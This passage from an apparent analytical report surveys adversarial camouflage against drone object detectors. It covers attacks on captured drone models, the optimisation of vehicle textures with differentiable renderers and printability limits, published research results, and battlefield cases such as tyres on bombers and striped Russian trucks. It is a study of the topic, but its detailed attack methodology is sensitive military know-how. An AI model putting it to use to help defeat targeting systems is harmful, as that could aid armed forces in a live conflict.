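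Wreckage shows what hardware Blue uses. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence published the components of the V2U, a Russian drone that can search for and select targets. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that its computer was a Chinese Leetop A203 built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin module. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that the Molniya drone that struck the Zaporizhzhia petrol station thirteen months later also carried a Jetson Orin. The module limits how large a network the drone can run at video speed, but it doesn't show which network the drone runs. *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (Calibre Defence) notes that many military AI companies, including Helsing and Skydio, build on Jetson computers.

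### What a captured drone gives back

Capturing a drone can give Red access it lacked at a distance, though how much depends on what survives the crash. If Red can read the memory and finds the weights there, it has white-box access and no longer needs a stand-in model. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators got at least the object-recognition code from the unencrypted computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike. Studying captured drones has become routine. *Що бачить російський дрон* (Matiushenko, 2026) describes a concealed Ukrainian workshop where specialists study the construction, software and radio frequencies of Russian drones almost without a break.

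If the drone's memory is encrypted but its computer still runs, Red can feed it images and watch the output. This is still query access, but it happens offline, so Blue wouldn't notice. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents an attack that uses only a detector's scores and stays within a fixed query limit. It strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and had a substantial effect on a transformer. If the computer doesn't output scores, Red can still record whether it locks on, but this is slower.

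Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer of a Russian drone development centre, says his team has done something like this. He told the state news agency TASS in December 2026 that his specialists had opened the "brains" of a Ukrainian Hornet drone and made it fly simulated missions, detecting and destroying targets, until they understood how it worked. He said they also gained access to its data libraries. Mironov (2026) relays the account in *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*, on the state news site Vesti.ru. It rests on Kuzyakin's word alone, but nothing in it is technically implausible.

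What Red learns this way is certain only for the version on that drone. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an army needs days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and then hours to distribute it as a software update. Noticing the attack may take much longer, since it depends on luck and spot checks.

A captured model can still be useful after Blue updates its own. If Blue only retrains the same design on the old footage plus some new footage, the captured model becomes an excellent stand-in for its successor. This resembles the second row of RAND's table, where Red had the data and the design but not the weights, and its attack lost only 2 points of effect. Changing the design or adding adversarial training would make the two versions differ more. Zhang and colleagues also considered keeping spare models in reserve, each trained on its own share of the data, and swapping one in after a theft,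 but splitting the data made the models more vulnerable. A single model trained on all the data kept 18 percent accuracy under an outsider's attack, while three models trained on a third each kept only 10 to 12 percent.

### Losses as feedback

Without a captured drone, Red can check its design only by sending trucks out. Suppose Blue's drones hit 60 percent of the plain trucks they attack and 40 percent of the painted ones. The earlier sample-size formula, with its 5 percent and 80 percent standard, then gives the number of attacks Red must record on each kind of truck:

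7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² = 94.1

or 95 after rounding up. Red would lose about 57 plain trucks and 38 painted ones to establish that the paint works. If it stopped after ten attacks on each kind, there would be a one in four chance that the painted trucks had done no better than the plain ones, even though the paint really helps. At two attacks a day on each kind, the full count takes about seven weeks. That is a long time on a front where, by the Azov officer's account, everything can change in three months.

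The true number is higher because attacks on the same day share weather, drone crews and software, so their outcomes are correlated. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of attacks in a group and *r* is the correlation between outcomes within it. With five attacks a day on each kind and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and Red needs 171 attacks on each.

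Counting attacks also leaves out the paint's best results, because Red has no attack to record when a drone flies over a painted truck and its detector reports nothing. To include those cases, Red has to count trips, and most trips end safely with or without the paint. If Blue hits plain trucks on 6 percent of trips and painted ones on 4 percent, Red needs about 1,860 trips of each kind by the same formula.

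Red would also have to choose at random which trucks to paint. A commander is more likely to give the new scheme to trucks with the most valuable loads or the best drivers, and the comparison would then also measure the effects of load and driver. Even a clean result would not show whether the paint had fooled the detector or the operator, or which part of the pattern to change next. Blue could more easily find out from the same encounters if it keeps its drones' video, because it can run the detector on every frame and compare the scores of painted and plain trucks.

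## How vehicle textures are optimised against object detectors

With a stand-in model, Red can calculate which pixels to change, but it can only change them by painting the truck. How the paint appears in an image depends on the light and the drone's position. To design a paint scheme, Red has to extend the calculation from the pixels back to the vehicle's surface.

### From pixels back to paint

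Researchers optimise the texture using a 3D computer model of the vehicle, like those in video games. The model consists of a mesh, thousands of small flat triangles that form the vehicle's shape, and a texture, a flat image that the software wraps around the mesh. The dots of this image are called texels. A program called a renderer then draws the vehicle as a camera at a given position would record it.

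In each round of optimisation, the software picks a camera position and a type of light, and the renderer draws the vehicle with its current texture. The software then pastes the drawing onto a background:

image = drawing × mask + background × (1 − mask)

The mask is 1 on the vehicle and 0 elsewhere. The stand-in detector processes the image, and a formula called the loss turns its boxes and scores into one number, which is high when the detector has found the vehicle. The computer then works backwards through the detector, the pasting step and the renderer to calculate how each texel affected the loss, and changes each texel slightly to reduce the loss.

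The backward step needs a differentiable renderer, which can calculate how a small change in the texture changes the image. Ordinary game engines aren't differentiable, and the renderers that are have often been crude. *TACO* (Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli, 2024) combines a simple differentiable renderer with a neural network trained to imitate the lighting of the game engine Unreal Engine 5. The network also receives a picture of the same truck in plain grey, which shows where the shadows fall.

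Red could also edit photographs instead of using a 3D model. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* does this, and states that its method gives up explicit modelling of the vehicle's shape, materials and changes of viewpoint.

### The objective, term by term

Red's task is to find the texture *T* that makes this sum as small as possible:

average over *c* of *L*(*T*, *c*) + *a* × *S*(*T*) + *b* × *P*(*T*)

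Here *c* is one viewing situation, made up of the camera's direction, height angle and distance, plus the light and the background. *L* is the detection loss in that situation, *S* is a penalty for fine detail, and *P* is a penalty for colours that a printer can't produce. The weights *a* and *b* set how much each penalty counts.

**The detection loss.** Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, lowered three things at once: the score for the class "car", a separate score for whether a box holds any object, and the overlap between the box and the car's true position. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, lowered the highest score of any class. Otherwise the detector might simply report the car as something else, and an operator watching the video would still have a box to look at. If *s* is that highest score, multiplied by the object score, their loss is

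*L* = −log(1 − *s*)

A score of 0.83 gives a loss of 1.77, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a score of 0.1 gives 0.11. The loss rises about five times as steeply at 0.83 as at 0.1, so the views in which the detector is most confident influence the next change to the texture most.

Averaging over situations, which researchers call expectation over transformation, keeps Red from getting a pattern that works only from one spot in one light. It also makes the attack much weaker. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports a simulated attack on a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. When each of 24 frames had its own patch, the model lost 47 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. When one patch had to work on every vehicle from every position, the model lost only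 6.5 percent.

**The penalty for fine detail.** In its usual form, *S* adds up the squared differences between neighbouring texels. A plain colour scores 0 and a fine black-and-white checkerboard scores very high. This makes the pattern look less like noise, and it also matters for the camera, which averages everything that falls within one pixel. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how much that is:

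texels per pixel = *R* × *g* / *s*

where *R* is the number of texels across the patch, *s* is now its width in metres, and *g* is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For their two-metre decal with 256 texels across and pixels of 5.6 centimetres, the answer is 7.2. The drone camera described at the start of the report, at a range of 400 metres, has pixels of about 24 centimetres. The answer is then 31, and the whole decal is about eight pixels wide. The detector would receive each block of 31 by 31 texels as a single colour. Shrestha and colleagues therefore don't rely on a penalty alone. They blur the texture by the right amount in every round, so that the optimisation cannot use detail the camera would lose.

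The penalty for unprintable colours, *P*, adds up the distance from each texel's colour to the nearest printable colour. Most researchers use a standard list of printable colours. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours on their own printer, scanned it and found that the printed colours were about 46 percent less saturated than the ones requested. A texture computed without this information would have lost much of its colour when printed.

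An army could also start from the paints it has. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* fixes a woodland, urban or desert palette in advance. The method scatters points over the fabric, gives each one a colour from the palette, and colours the rest of the fabric to match the nearest point. The optimisation can only move the points, and the result looks like ordinary splinter camouflage.

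These restrictions generally weaken the attack. Shrestha and colleagues compared two patches of the same size, one with every texel chosen freely and one with all their restrictions. The restrictions cut the number of adjustable values from 196,608 to 378 and the success rate against the segmentation model from 4.2 to 0.1 percent. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports the same trade-off for overhead views. Unrestricted textures were highly effective, while practical ones were easier to make but less effective. Changing the vehicle's shape as well recovered most of the lost effectiveness.

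### From patches to whole vehicles

In 2017 Brown and colleagues showed that a small patch could determine a classifier's output whatever else was in the picture. A flat patch on a truck's door doesn't work when the camera sees only the roof, so researchers moved on to covering the whole vehicle. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) names CAMOU, from 2018, as the first such method. Its developers had no differentiable renderer, so they trained a neural network to imitate the game engine and the detector together, then optimised the pattern against that network.

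In FCA, Wang and colleagues used a differentiable renderer to optimise a pattern covering the whole car except its glass, tyres and lights. They printed the pattern, stuck it on a toy car and took 144 photographs. YOLOv5 detected the plain toy in every photograph and the covered one in 65 percent. Mask R-CNN detected the plain toy in 97 percent and the covered one in 29 percent.

DTA followed in 2022, with a renderer that could reproduce shadows and reflections. ACTIVE, from the same South Korean group, projects its pattern onto the vehicle from three directions, so one pattern fits vehicles of different shapes. *RAUCA* (2024) added weather, and according to Dimitriu and colleagues, it uses the background pictures to simulate rain, fog and different times of day.

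Progress came mostly from better rendering. Suryanto and colleagues showed this by moving earlier textures from the software that produced them onto the same car in Unreal Engine 4, which renders light more realistically. They tested the textures against YOLOv3, the detector that all of them had been designed to fool.

| Texture | AP in its own software | AP in Unreal Engine 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain car) | – | 100 |
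| DAS (2021, covers part of the car) | 89 | 96 |
| FCA | 52 | 92 |
| DTA | 17 | 42 |
| ACTIVE | 1 | 7 |

FCA lost almost all its effect because reflections on the metal hid the pattern, and its own renderer had no such reflections. In another test, Suryanto and colleagues switched parts of their method on and off. The average AP was 59 without their improved projection and random changes of scale and brightness, and 24 with both. Changing the combination of loss terms in the full version moved the AP only between 20 and 28. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also treats the renderer's realism as largely setting the limit on what an attack can achieve, so it moves older methods into one renderer before comparing them.

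Only part of the drop in such tables comes from optimisation. In a wider test with many camera positions, a random pattern lowered YOLOv3's AP from 91 to 70, while ACTIVE lowered it to 20. Any result for a computed texture needs a comparison with a random pattern to show how much of the drop an unusual paint scheme would cause anyway.

### Three recent methods

Work since August 2025 has gone in three directions. Liang and colleagues, whose results on unseen detectors appeared in the previous section, improved how the texture changes from round to round, with a method they call gradient calibration. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the renderer. Shrestha and colleagues included the printer and the camera in the calculation, for a decal on a single flat panel that a drone views from nearly straight above.

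| | Gradient calibration (August 2025) | R-PGA (March 2026) | Printable decals (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked model | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3 | SegFormer-B0 (segmentation) and RetinaNet (detector) |
| Unseen models | Five detectors | Five detectors and two much larger models | Nine models, three of them detectors |
| Simulator, attacked model | AP 90 → 2 | AP 53 → 2 | RetinaNet misses 3.4% of vehicles with an ordinary decal, 5.1% with the computed one |
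| Simulator, unseen models | AP 90–98 → 6–28 | AP 57–74 → 2–25; larger models 90 → 74 and 94 → 67 | At most 2.6 points more misses by any detector than with an ordinary decal |
| Printed test | 1:24 model car | 1:24 model car | Two die-cast model vehicles |
| Printed result | AP 91 → 56 in a retest by Lou and colleagues | AP 91 → 28 | No success in 21 attempts |

The columns aren't directly comparable. Shrestha and colleagues count vehicles that the model detected without the decal but missed with it, and do not report AP. Lou and colleagues included views from directly overhead and six kinds of weather, which probably explains why YOLOv3 scored only 53 on the plain car.

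#### Gradient calibration

Liang and colleagues found that the standard procedure leaves the pattern patchy. When the simulated camera is close, the renderer reads the colour of most texels on the visible side, but from farther away it reads only scattered ones. Each round changes only the texels the renderer read. To fix this, the researchers copy each change to nearby texels that the renderer skipped.

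The other fault is that views can work against each other. Suppose the view from the left calls for changing two texels by (2, 0), and the view from the front calls for (−1, 1). The sum is (1, 1), so the front view has cancelled half of what the left view needed. Liang and colleagues begin with the view in which the detector still does best, here the left one. They then remove from every other change the part that lies along it, in either direction:

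(−1, 1) − (−0.5) × (2, 0) = (0, 1)

The sum is now (2, 1), and the difficult view gets its full change. On YOLOv3, the copying step alone lowered the AP from 12 to 3, removing conflicts alone lowered it to 9, and doing both lowered it to 2.

The simulated car was an Audi E-Tron. The texture was least effective when the camera was level with the car, where the detector's average precision (AP) was 13, because the detector could recognise the uncovered tyres. Weather made little difference, with AP ranging from 2 to 5 and peaking in bright noon light. The texture worked less well on a printed 1:24 model of the car than in the simulator, and it was again least effective at low angles.

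#### Relightable Gaussian splatting

R-PGA replaces the mesh with 3D Gaussian splatting. Software uses photographs of the vehicle from many sides to build a cloud of small, soft, partly transparent ellipsoids, each with its own position, shape and colour. It then adjusts them until the cloud looks like the photographs from every side. The technique is fast, realistic and differentiable. It also lets Red work from photographs of a parked truck instead of a designer's 3D model.

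The ordinary form of the technique lets each ellipsoid change colour with the viewing angle, which is how it imitates glare. Optimising these colours will produce a car that has one pattern from the left and another from the front, and nobody can paint such a car. Lou and colleagues therefore gave each ellipsoid a fixed surface colour, plus values for roughness and metallic shine, and kept the lighting separate. The optimisation changes only the surface colour, while the software varies the lighting and another neural network adjusts the background to match.

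R-PGA also changes how the objective averages over situations. The average can be low even if the detector always finds the car in a few situations, such as a low view with the wheels showing. R-PGA therefore keeps a running difficulty score for each situation and chooses harder ones more often, with probability proportional to *e* to the power of the score. Between a situation with a score of 2 and one with a score of 0, it picks the first 88 percent of the time. The average AP over the six ordinary detectors was 10 without this step and 7 with it.

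The two larger models, DINO and GLIP, detected the textured car far better, with APs of 74 and 67. Blue could run recorded video through such a model at headquarters to look for vehicles the drone's smaller detector missed.

#### From the simulator to a printed car

Lou and colleagues also printed several older textures and put them on 1:24 models of the Audi Q5. They took about 1,200 photographs of each, in strong, normal and low light, at distances equivalent to 5 to 12 metres from a real car. These tests are the best available measure of how much effectiveness a texture loses between simulation and the physical world. GRAC, in the table, is another 2025 method by some of the same researchers. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) is the extended version of RAUCA.

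| Texture | AP of YOLOv3 in the simulator | AP of YOLOv3 on the printed model |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain car) | 53 | 91 |
| DTA | 35 | 83 |
| ACTIVE | 19 | 33 |
| GRAC | 15 | 63 |
| Gradient calibration | 12 | 56 |
| RAUCA, extended version | 11 | 35 |
| R-PGA | 2 | 28 |

The simulator rankings did not predict the printed rankings well. ACTIVE came fifth of six in the simulator but second when printed, ahead of three newer methods that had beaten it in the simulator. Lighting caused much of the difference. With the gradient calibration texture, AP fell to 23 in normal light but was 64 in strong light and 82 in low light. With R-PGA, which was trained under varying light, AP stayed between 18 and 36.

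The plain car also scored much higher in the printed test, so the photographs were easier for the detector than the simulated images, which accounts for some of the rise in the right-hand column. The R-PGA team also had a reason to want its own method to outperform the older ones, although Jiawei Liang, lead author on the gradient calibration paper, also co-wrote R-PGA.

#### Decals for a view from above

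Shrestha and colleagues cover only part of the vehicle, with one flat, two-metre-square decal that the attacker prints and sticks on a roof or cargo bed. They tested it in a simulated city, from heights of 19 to 63 metres, on a box truck and two pickups that they had not used in the optimisation.

An ordinary decal of the same size served as the control for every result. Between half and nine tenths of the detectors' misses also occurred with the ordinary decal, so much of the computed decal's apparent success against detectors came from having any large object on the roof. Segmentation models were easier to fool. SegFormer-B0 missed 12.7 percent of vehicles with the computed decal and 0.1 percent with the ordinary one.

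Over three repeated runs, restricting the decals to colours the printer could produce made the attack stronger on three of six segmentation models and weaker on two of four detectors. The researchers suspected that duller colours might survive being photographed better, but tests with eleven more decals did not support this. Three random palettes with the same number of colours and similar lightness and saturation gave success rates of 3.5, 11.3 and 13.6 percent on SegFormer-B0. The choice of hues evidently matters, but no one yet knows why.

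For the printed test, the team put the decal on two die-cast vehicles and photographed each position with and without it. In 21 pairs the camera's distance corresponded to a height within the simulated range. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 pictures without the decal and in all 21 with it. With no success in 21 attempts, the highest true success rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is

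1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

or 13.3 percent. The paper compares this with a simulated rate of 12.1 percent, which lies just below the limit. If the printed decal had really worked 12.1 percent of the time, there would still have been a 7 percent chance of seeing no success at all. The test therefore rules out a strong effect but can't show whether printing destroyed a weak one. The team estimates that it would take about a hundred pairs to find out.

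### What the method requires of Red

Red has to control most of the vehicle's surface. That is easy for its own trucks, but soldiers change the surface when they load the trucks, patch them and drive them through mud, and no paint scheme covers the windscreen or the tyres. A supply truck treated as a box eight metres long, two and a half wide and three high has 83 square metres of sides, ends and roof, so a column of twenty would need about 1,660 square metres of printed film or precisely painted surface. The texture is useful only against cameras that record colour.

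Optimising a texture takes only hours of computing, as it does for a patch. Liang and colleagues went through 20,000 simulated images three times, and each round of optimisation took about 0.14 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor. Even at one image per round, the total is under two and a half hours. Photographing the vehicle, building the 3D model, and printing and fitting the texture would take much longer, probably days for the first truck and less for each additional truck of the same type. Red could save some of that time with a repeating pattern like ACTIVE's, which doesn't depend on the vehicle's exact shape.

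Red also needs a stand-in model close enough to Blue's detector. Blue may have hardened its detector, but that does not guarantee protection. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) reports a 75.6 percent success rate against an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN. Blue can compute the same textures itself, and *RAUCA* recommends using them to train detectors and to test them before deployment.

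All the printed tests of whole-vehicle textures described here used toys or scale models. ACTIVE used 1:10 Teslas, on which YOLOv3's AP fell from 91 to 9 and the newer YOLOv7's from 95 to 49. The extended RAUCA study used 4,032 photographs of 1:12 Audis and reports camera distances of 5 and 10 centimetres, equivalent to 0.6 and 1.2 metres from a real car. A scale model reproduces the angles and the number of pixels, but not the weathering of full-size paint or the haze over a long distance.

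### Cars, trucks and military vehicles

None of the three recent methods has a published result on a military vehicle. Liang et al. and Lou et al. used Audis, and Shrestha et al. used civilian pickups and a box truck. FCA has co-authors at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, and South Korea's Agency for Defense Development paid for part of ACTIVE, but both teams also designed their textures on cars. One reason is that the public detectors researchers attack are trained on the COCO photographs, whose labelled classes include cars, trucks and buses but no tanks.

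The closest evidence for supply trucks comes from Dimitriu and colleagues, who optimised a texture for one truck model in Unreal Engine 5 and reduced YOLOv8's average precision (AP) to 1 on new simulated images. Suryanto and colleagues put their car texture on simulated trucks and buses, where it worked better than the older textures.

Few tests have used military objects. *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (2024) lowered the share of correct detections of a simulated warplane by 17 to 20 percentage points, much less than similar work achieves on cars. The aircraft model had no proper texture map, so pictures pasted on it came out distorted, and patterns that started from a plain colour worked best. *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (2022) cites a 2019 study by Aurdal and colleagues on adversarial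 camouflage for naval vessels. The Voronoi patterns have a stated defence purpose, but their designers tested them on people. No texture hides a tank's tracks, turret or gun barrel, and if tyres alone were enough for a detector to find an Audi at ground level, these parts would probably help it at least as much.

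## Conventional concealment compared with optimised textures

Researchers have mostly tested computed textures on model cars, while armies hide real vehicles under nets, branches, tarpaulins and ordinary paint. Making a computed texture takes a stand-in model, a renderer and a printer, so it is worth the effort only if it protects a truck better than these older methods do.

### What paint, nets and covers do to each sensor

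Green and brown paint brings a vehicle's colours closer to those of the ground, and irregular patches of several shades break up its outline. Modern patterns repeat similar shapes at different sizes, so that some still work when the viewer is too far away to see the small ones. The Economist reported in 2023 that, by one estimate, such patterns had cut the distance at which the naked eye quickly spots a soldier by a fifth in two decades. SpzToid posted the passage on Slashdot in *Better camouflage is needed to hide from new electronic sensors*. A reduction of a fifth in that distance shrinks the area from which someone can quickly spot the soldier by 36 percent, because area scales with the square of distance.

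Some cameras also record near-infrared light, which lies just beyond red. Living leaves reflect it strongly but ordinary green paint reflects much less, so a truck that matches a hedge to the eye can show up as a dark block. Armies use special paints to narrow this gap.

Thermal cameras are a bigger problem, and a cheap one costs about $1,000, according to the same Economist passage. They record the radiation a surface gives off, which depends on its temperature and on its emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the surface radiates. The surface also reflects some radiation from its surroundings. The temperature it appears to have is roughly given by

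*A*⁴ = *e* × *T*⁴ + (1 − *e*) × *S*⁴

where *A* is the apparent temperature, *e* the emissivity, *T* the true temperature and *S* the temperature of the surroundings, all in kelvin. Take an engine cover at 40 °C in surroundings at 10 °C. With ordinary paint, whose emissivity is about 0.95, it looks like 39 °C. With a special coating of emissivity 0.6 it looks like 29 °C, which is still 19 degrees warmer than the ground. Good thermal covers therefore also insulate, with a layer of air between the hot metal and the outer skin. The heat still has to escape somewhere, preferably on a side the camera can't see.

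| Method | Colour camera | Thermal camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint in local colours | Lowers contrast, most usefully at long range | Little effect with ordinary paint | No effect with ordinary paint |
| Net over a parked vehicle | Hides outline, shadow and shiny glass | Breaks up the heat pattern until the net warms up | Some nets scatter or absorb the pulses |
| Cut branches | Good match until the leaves wilt | Shades the metal from the sun | Little effect |
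| Thermal cover | As good as its colour | Cools the visible surface | Depends on the material |
| Boards, cages and sheds | Change the outline | Hide some hot parts | Change the echo, and may enlarge it |

The last row covers shape disruption, which on the Ukrainian front is often a side effect of physical protection. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes logs strapped to Russian trucks as makeshift armour, and the cages, nets and spikes that crews of both armies later fitted against drones. Some Russian tanks, nicknamed turtles, now drive under a metal shed. Crews add this protection to stop warheads, but a detector trained on pictures of bare tanks will also have had no examples of the resulting shape.

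Most of these methods suit a parked vehicle. A truck on a supply road can't keep a net spread over itself and its shadow, and its movement and dust give it away whatever its colour. Small Wars Journal's *Train to Lie* (2026) argues more broadly that drones and the variety of sensors have made traditional hiding insufficient, and that the US Army should also train small units to deceive.

### Where a computed texture is better and where it is worse

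The main advantage of an optimised texture is that it doesn't need to match the background. In principle it can hide a truck in the middle of a pale road in full sun, where green paint is useless and a net is impractical. Conventional methods are better in most other respects.

Painted stripes are cheaper than optimised textures. The supply truck, treated as a box in the previous section, has 83 square metres of sides, ends and roof. Painting white stripes over half of that takes about four litres of paint, at a typical ten square metres per litre. Covering the whole surface with printed film would cost about $1,250 at an assumed $15 a square metre, excluding the work of computing the pattern and fitting the film around the door handles.

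Conventional methods also need no knowledge of Blue's model. Red has to know the landscape, the season and the kinds of sensor overhead, all of which it can observe. If Blue replaces its detector, a net still covers the truck, whereas a texture designed against a stand-in for the old detector may stop working.

Mud shows the clearest difference between ordinary camouflage and computed textures. It usually helps ordinary camouflage because it has the colour of the ground, but its effect on a computed texture is harder to predict. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, from the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB, provides indirect evidence. When its optimised patterns kept their shapes but took their colours from another palette, they did no better than random patterns. Changing a single colour did less harm, although in one pattern lightening the dark green almost to lime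 raised the detector's average precision by about 17 points. A layer of mud or a summer of sun changes every colour at once, though usually by less than a swap from a woodland to a desert palette.

A texture computed for colour cameras has no more effect than ordinary paint outside visible light. Researchers can also compute patterns for thermal cameras. The Fraunhofer paper cites work by Zhu and colleagues, who sewed aerogel, a very light insulating material, into clothing in a pattern resembling a QR code. Thermal detectors failed to find the wearers even when they moved. But that clothing needs separate optimisation and materials, so Red would have to combine it with a pattern for colour cameras to evade both.

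### Tyres on bombers

From around August 2023, Russian ground crews laid old tyres on the wings and fuselages of parked bombers and strike aircraft. A satellite photograph of 28 August shows them on a Tu-95MS, a large propeller-driven bomber, at the Engels-2 air base. The defence news site The War Zone was the first to suggest that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian cruise missiles and drones that find their targets by image matching.

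An image-matching seeker carries a stored picture of its target. Near the end of the flight, it compares this picture with each part of its camera view and steers for the best match if the similarity is high enough. Suppose it divides the picture of a bomber into 100 cells and requires 70 to match. If tyres laid on the bomber change 40 cells, only 60 can match, and the seeker rejects the right aircraft. Ukraine's engineers could respond by lowering the requirement, which risks matching something else, or by storing a picture of a bomber with tyres on it.

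In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, mentioned the tyres in a talk about AI models and their data. She called them a classic unclassified example and said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Her remark supports only part of The War Zone's theory, though Newdick treats it as confirmation. Moore was describing trained recognition models, which differ from systems that match a target to a stored picture. In the passage Newdick quotes, she gave no test results and said nothing about Russian intentions. The tyres could plausibly trouble both kinds of system, but nobody has shown publicly that they saved an aircraft.

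Red needed very little access to put tyres on its aircraft. The aircraft were on its own airfield and the tyres were scrap. Red only had to guess that something overhead was comparing shapes, and it didn't have to be right about the software. The tyres didn't fool people, since analysts could still identify the type of bomber under them from a satellite picture. They also didn't hide the airfield, so a missile could still fly to a known parking spot, whatever the aircraft looked like.

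Newdick adds that Russian warships based in Crimea received special shading in the same period to break up their silhouettes, for the same purpose.

### Striped trucks

At the end of May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted in unusual patterns began to circulate on social media. According to Newdick, they showed two heavy models, the Ural and the KAMAZ, some with fairly straight zebra stripes and others with swirling, leaf-like shapes. The crews had put white paint, possibly with some black, over the usual dark green, covering most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres.

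A Russian blogger described the paint as a defence against the AI-assisted final approach of Ukraine's Hornet drones. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) reports this explanation and the view of James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, that the paint is almost certainly meant to complicate targeting.

Reporters quickly compared the trucks to the dazzle paint of the First World War, which the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917, but the comparison is only partly apt. Dazzle left a ship visible, but its bold shapes made it hard for a submarine's crew to judge the ship's speed and heading, which they needed to aim a torpedo at where the ship would be a minute later. A drone that homes in on a truck corrects its course all the way and doesn't need that estimate, so if the stripes work, they must work by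 a different mechanism.

Todd Humphreys, who works on navigation and drones at the University of Texas at Austin, said in Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the images the classifier learned from. During training, the engineers correct the network's answers only on the pictures they have, so training doesn't determine the score for a picture unlike any of those. A striped truck might get 0.2 instead of 0.8, be classified as something else, or still get 0.8.

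The explanation is sound, but it predicts an uncertain score, not necessarily a low one. A striped truck still has many familiar features, including a cab, a long cargo bed and a straight-edged shadow, and it drives on a road. Engineers also commonly randomise the colours and brightness of training pictures so that the network depends less on colour.

The nearest laboratory result is Suryanto and colleagues' random pattern on a simulated car, which lowered YOLOv3's AP by less than a third as much as their optimised texture did. If striped paint behaves like a random pattern, an unprepared detector would miss noticeably more trucks but still find most of them. The Russian crews may have done slightly better by painting the wheels, since detectors in other experiments found textured cars by their uncovered tyres, but wheels are hard to see from a high-flying drone.

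It also matters which part of the attack the paint is supposed to disrupt. Newdick thinks it is the search, when software scans the road for anything that looks like a truck. The Russian blogger named the final approach. By then a Hornet's operator has normally put the cursor on the truck, and a tracker may follow that patch of the picture whatever it shows. Stripes would give such a tracker sharp edges to follow, though evenly repeated ones could make it jump from one stripe to the next.

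#### Doubts on both sides

Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands Ukraine's 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment, told Army TV on 3 June that the paint would not hinder strikes in any way. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," he said, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). Kolesnyk has direct experience of drone strikes, and his claim is believable where an operator picks the target. But he gave no figures, he spoke only days after the first photographs appeared, and a commander has reason to tell the enemy that a countermeasure is useless. UNITED24 is also backed by the Ukrainian government.

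Some Russians agreed with Kolesnyk. One blogger quoted by Modern Ghana thought breaking up the silhouette was unlikely to affect modern algorithms, but added that "only actual combat experience will tell for sure". He is a somewhat more credible source than Kolesnyk because he was doubting his own side's measure, though he offered no data either.

Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, told Modern Ghana that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine colour and thermal cameras, and that paint doesn't change a vehicle's appearance in infrared. Her point about paint is nearly right, but dark stripes warm up more than white ones in strong sun, so a thermal camera may pick up a faint pattern on a bright day. The engine, exhaust and tyres still show up as hot, and the stripes mostly vanish after dark. Nick Reynolds, a land warfare specialist at the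 Royal United Services Institute in London, said the paint's effect on such drones depends on how they combine their cameras and whether crews pair the paint with thermal camouflage.

Newdick objects that the trucks are far easier for a person to see than plain ones. He thinks the paint makes sense only where no Ukrainian is watching, even through a camera. It also identifies a truck as hostile, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like that, and Ukraine can train its detectors to recognise the pattern, at the risk of new false alarms. Humphreys estimated that this would take thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint and start the cycle again. Experts cited in Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* likewise expected any vivid pattern to be useful only briefly.

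#### No published measurement

No measurement of the stripes' effect appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Economist covered the contest between camouflage and machine vision in July. The summary in Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) repeats the training-data explanation and calls machine vision brittle because models often depend on a few specific features. It gives no loss rates or detector scores.

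The best indirect evidence that the new camouflage affected detectors is the laboratory's June note, which reports that Ukrainian forces confirmed they were adapting to it. An army is unlikely to spend effort on paint that makes no difference, but it might adapt as a precaution, and Ukraine regularly retrains its detectors on new footage anyway. On the available evidence, the stripes probably caused some detectors to miss some trucks for some weeks.

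### Hiding from the detector and the operator at once

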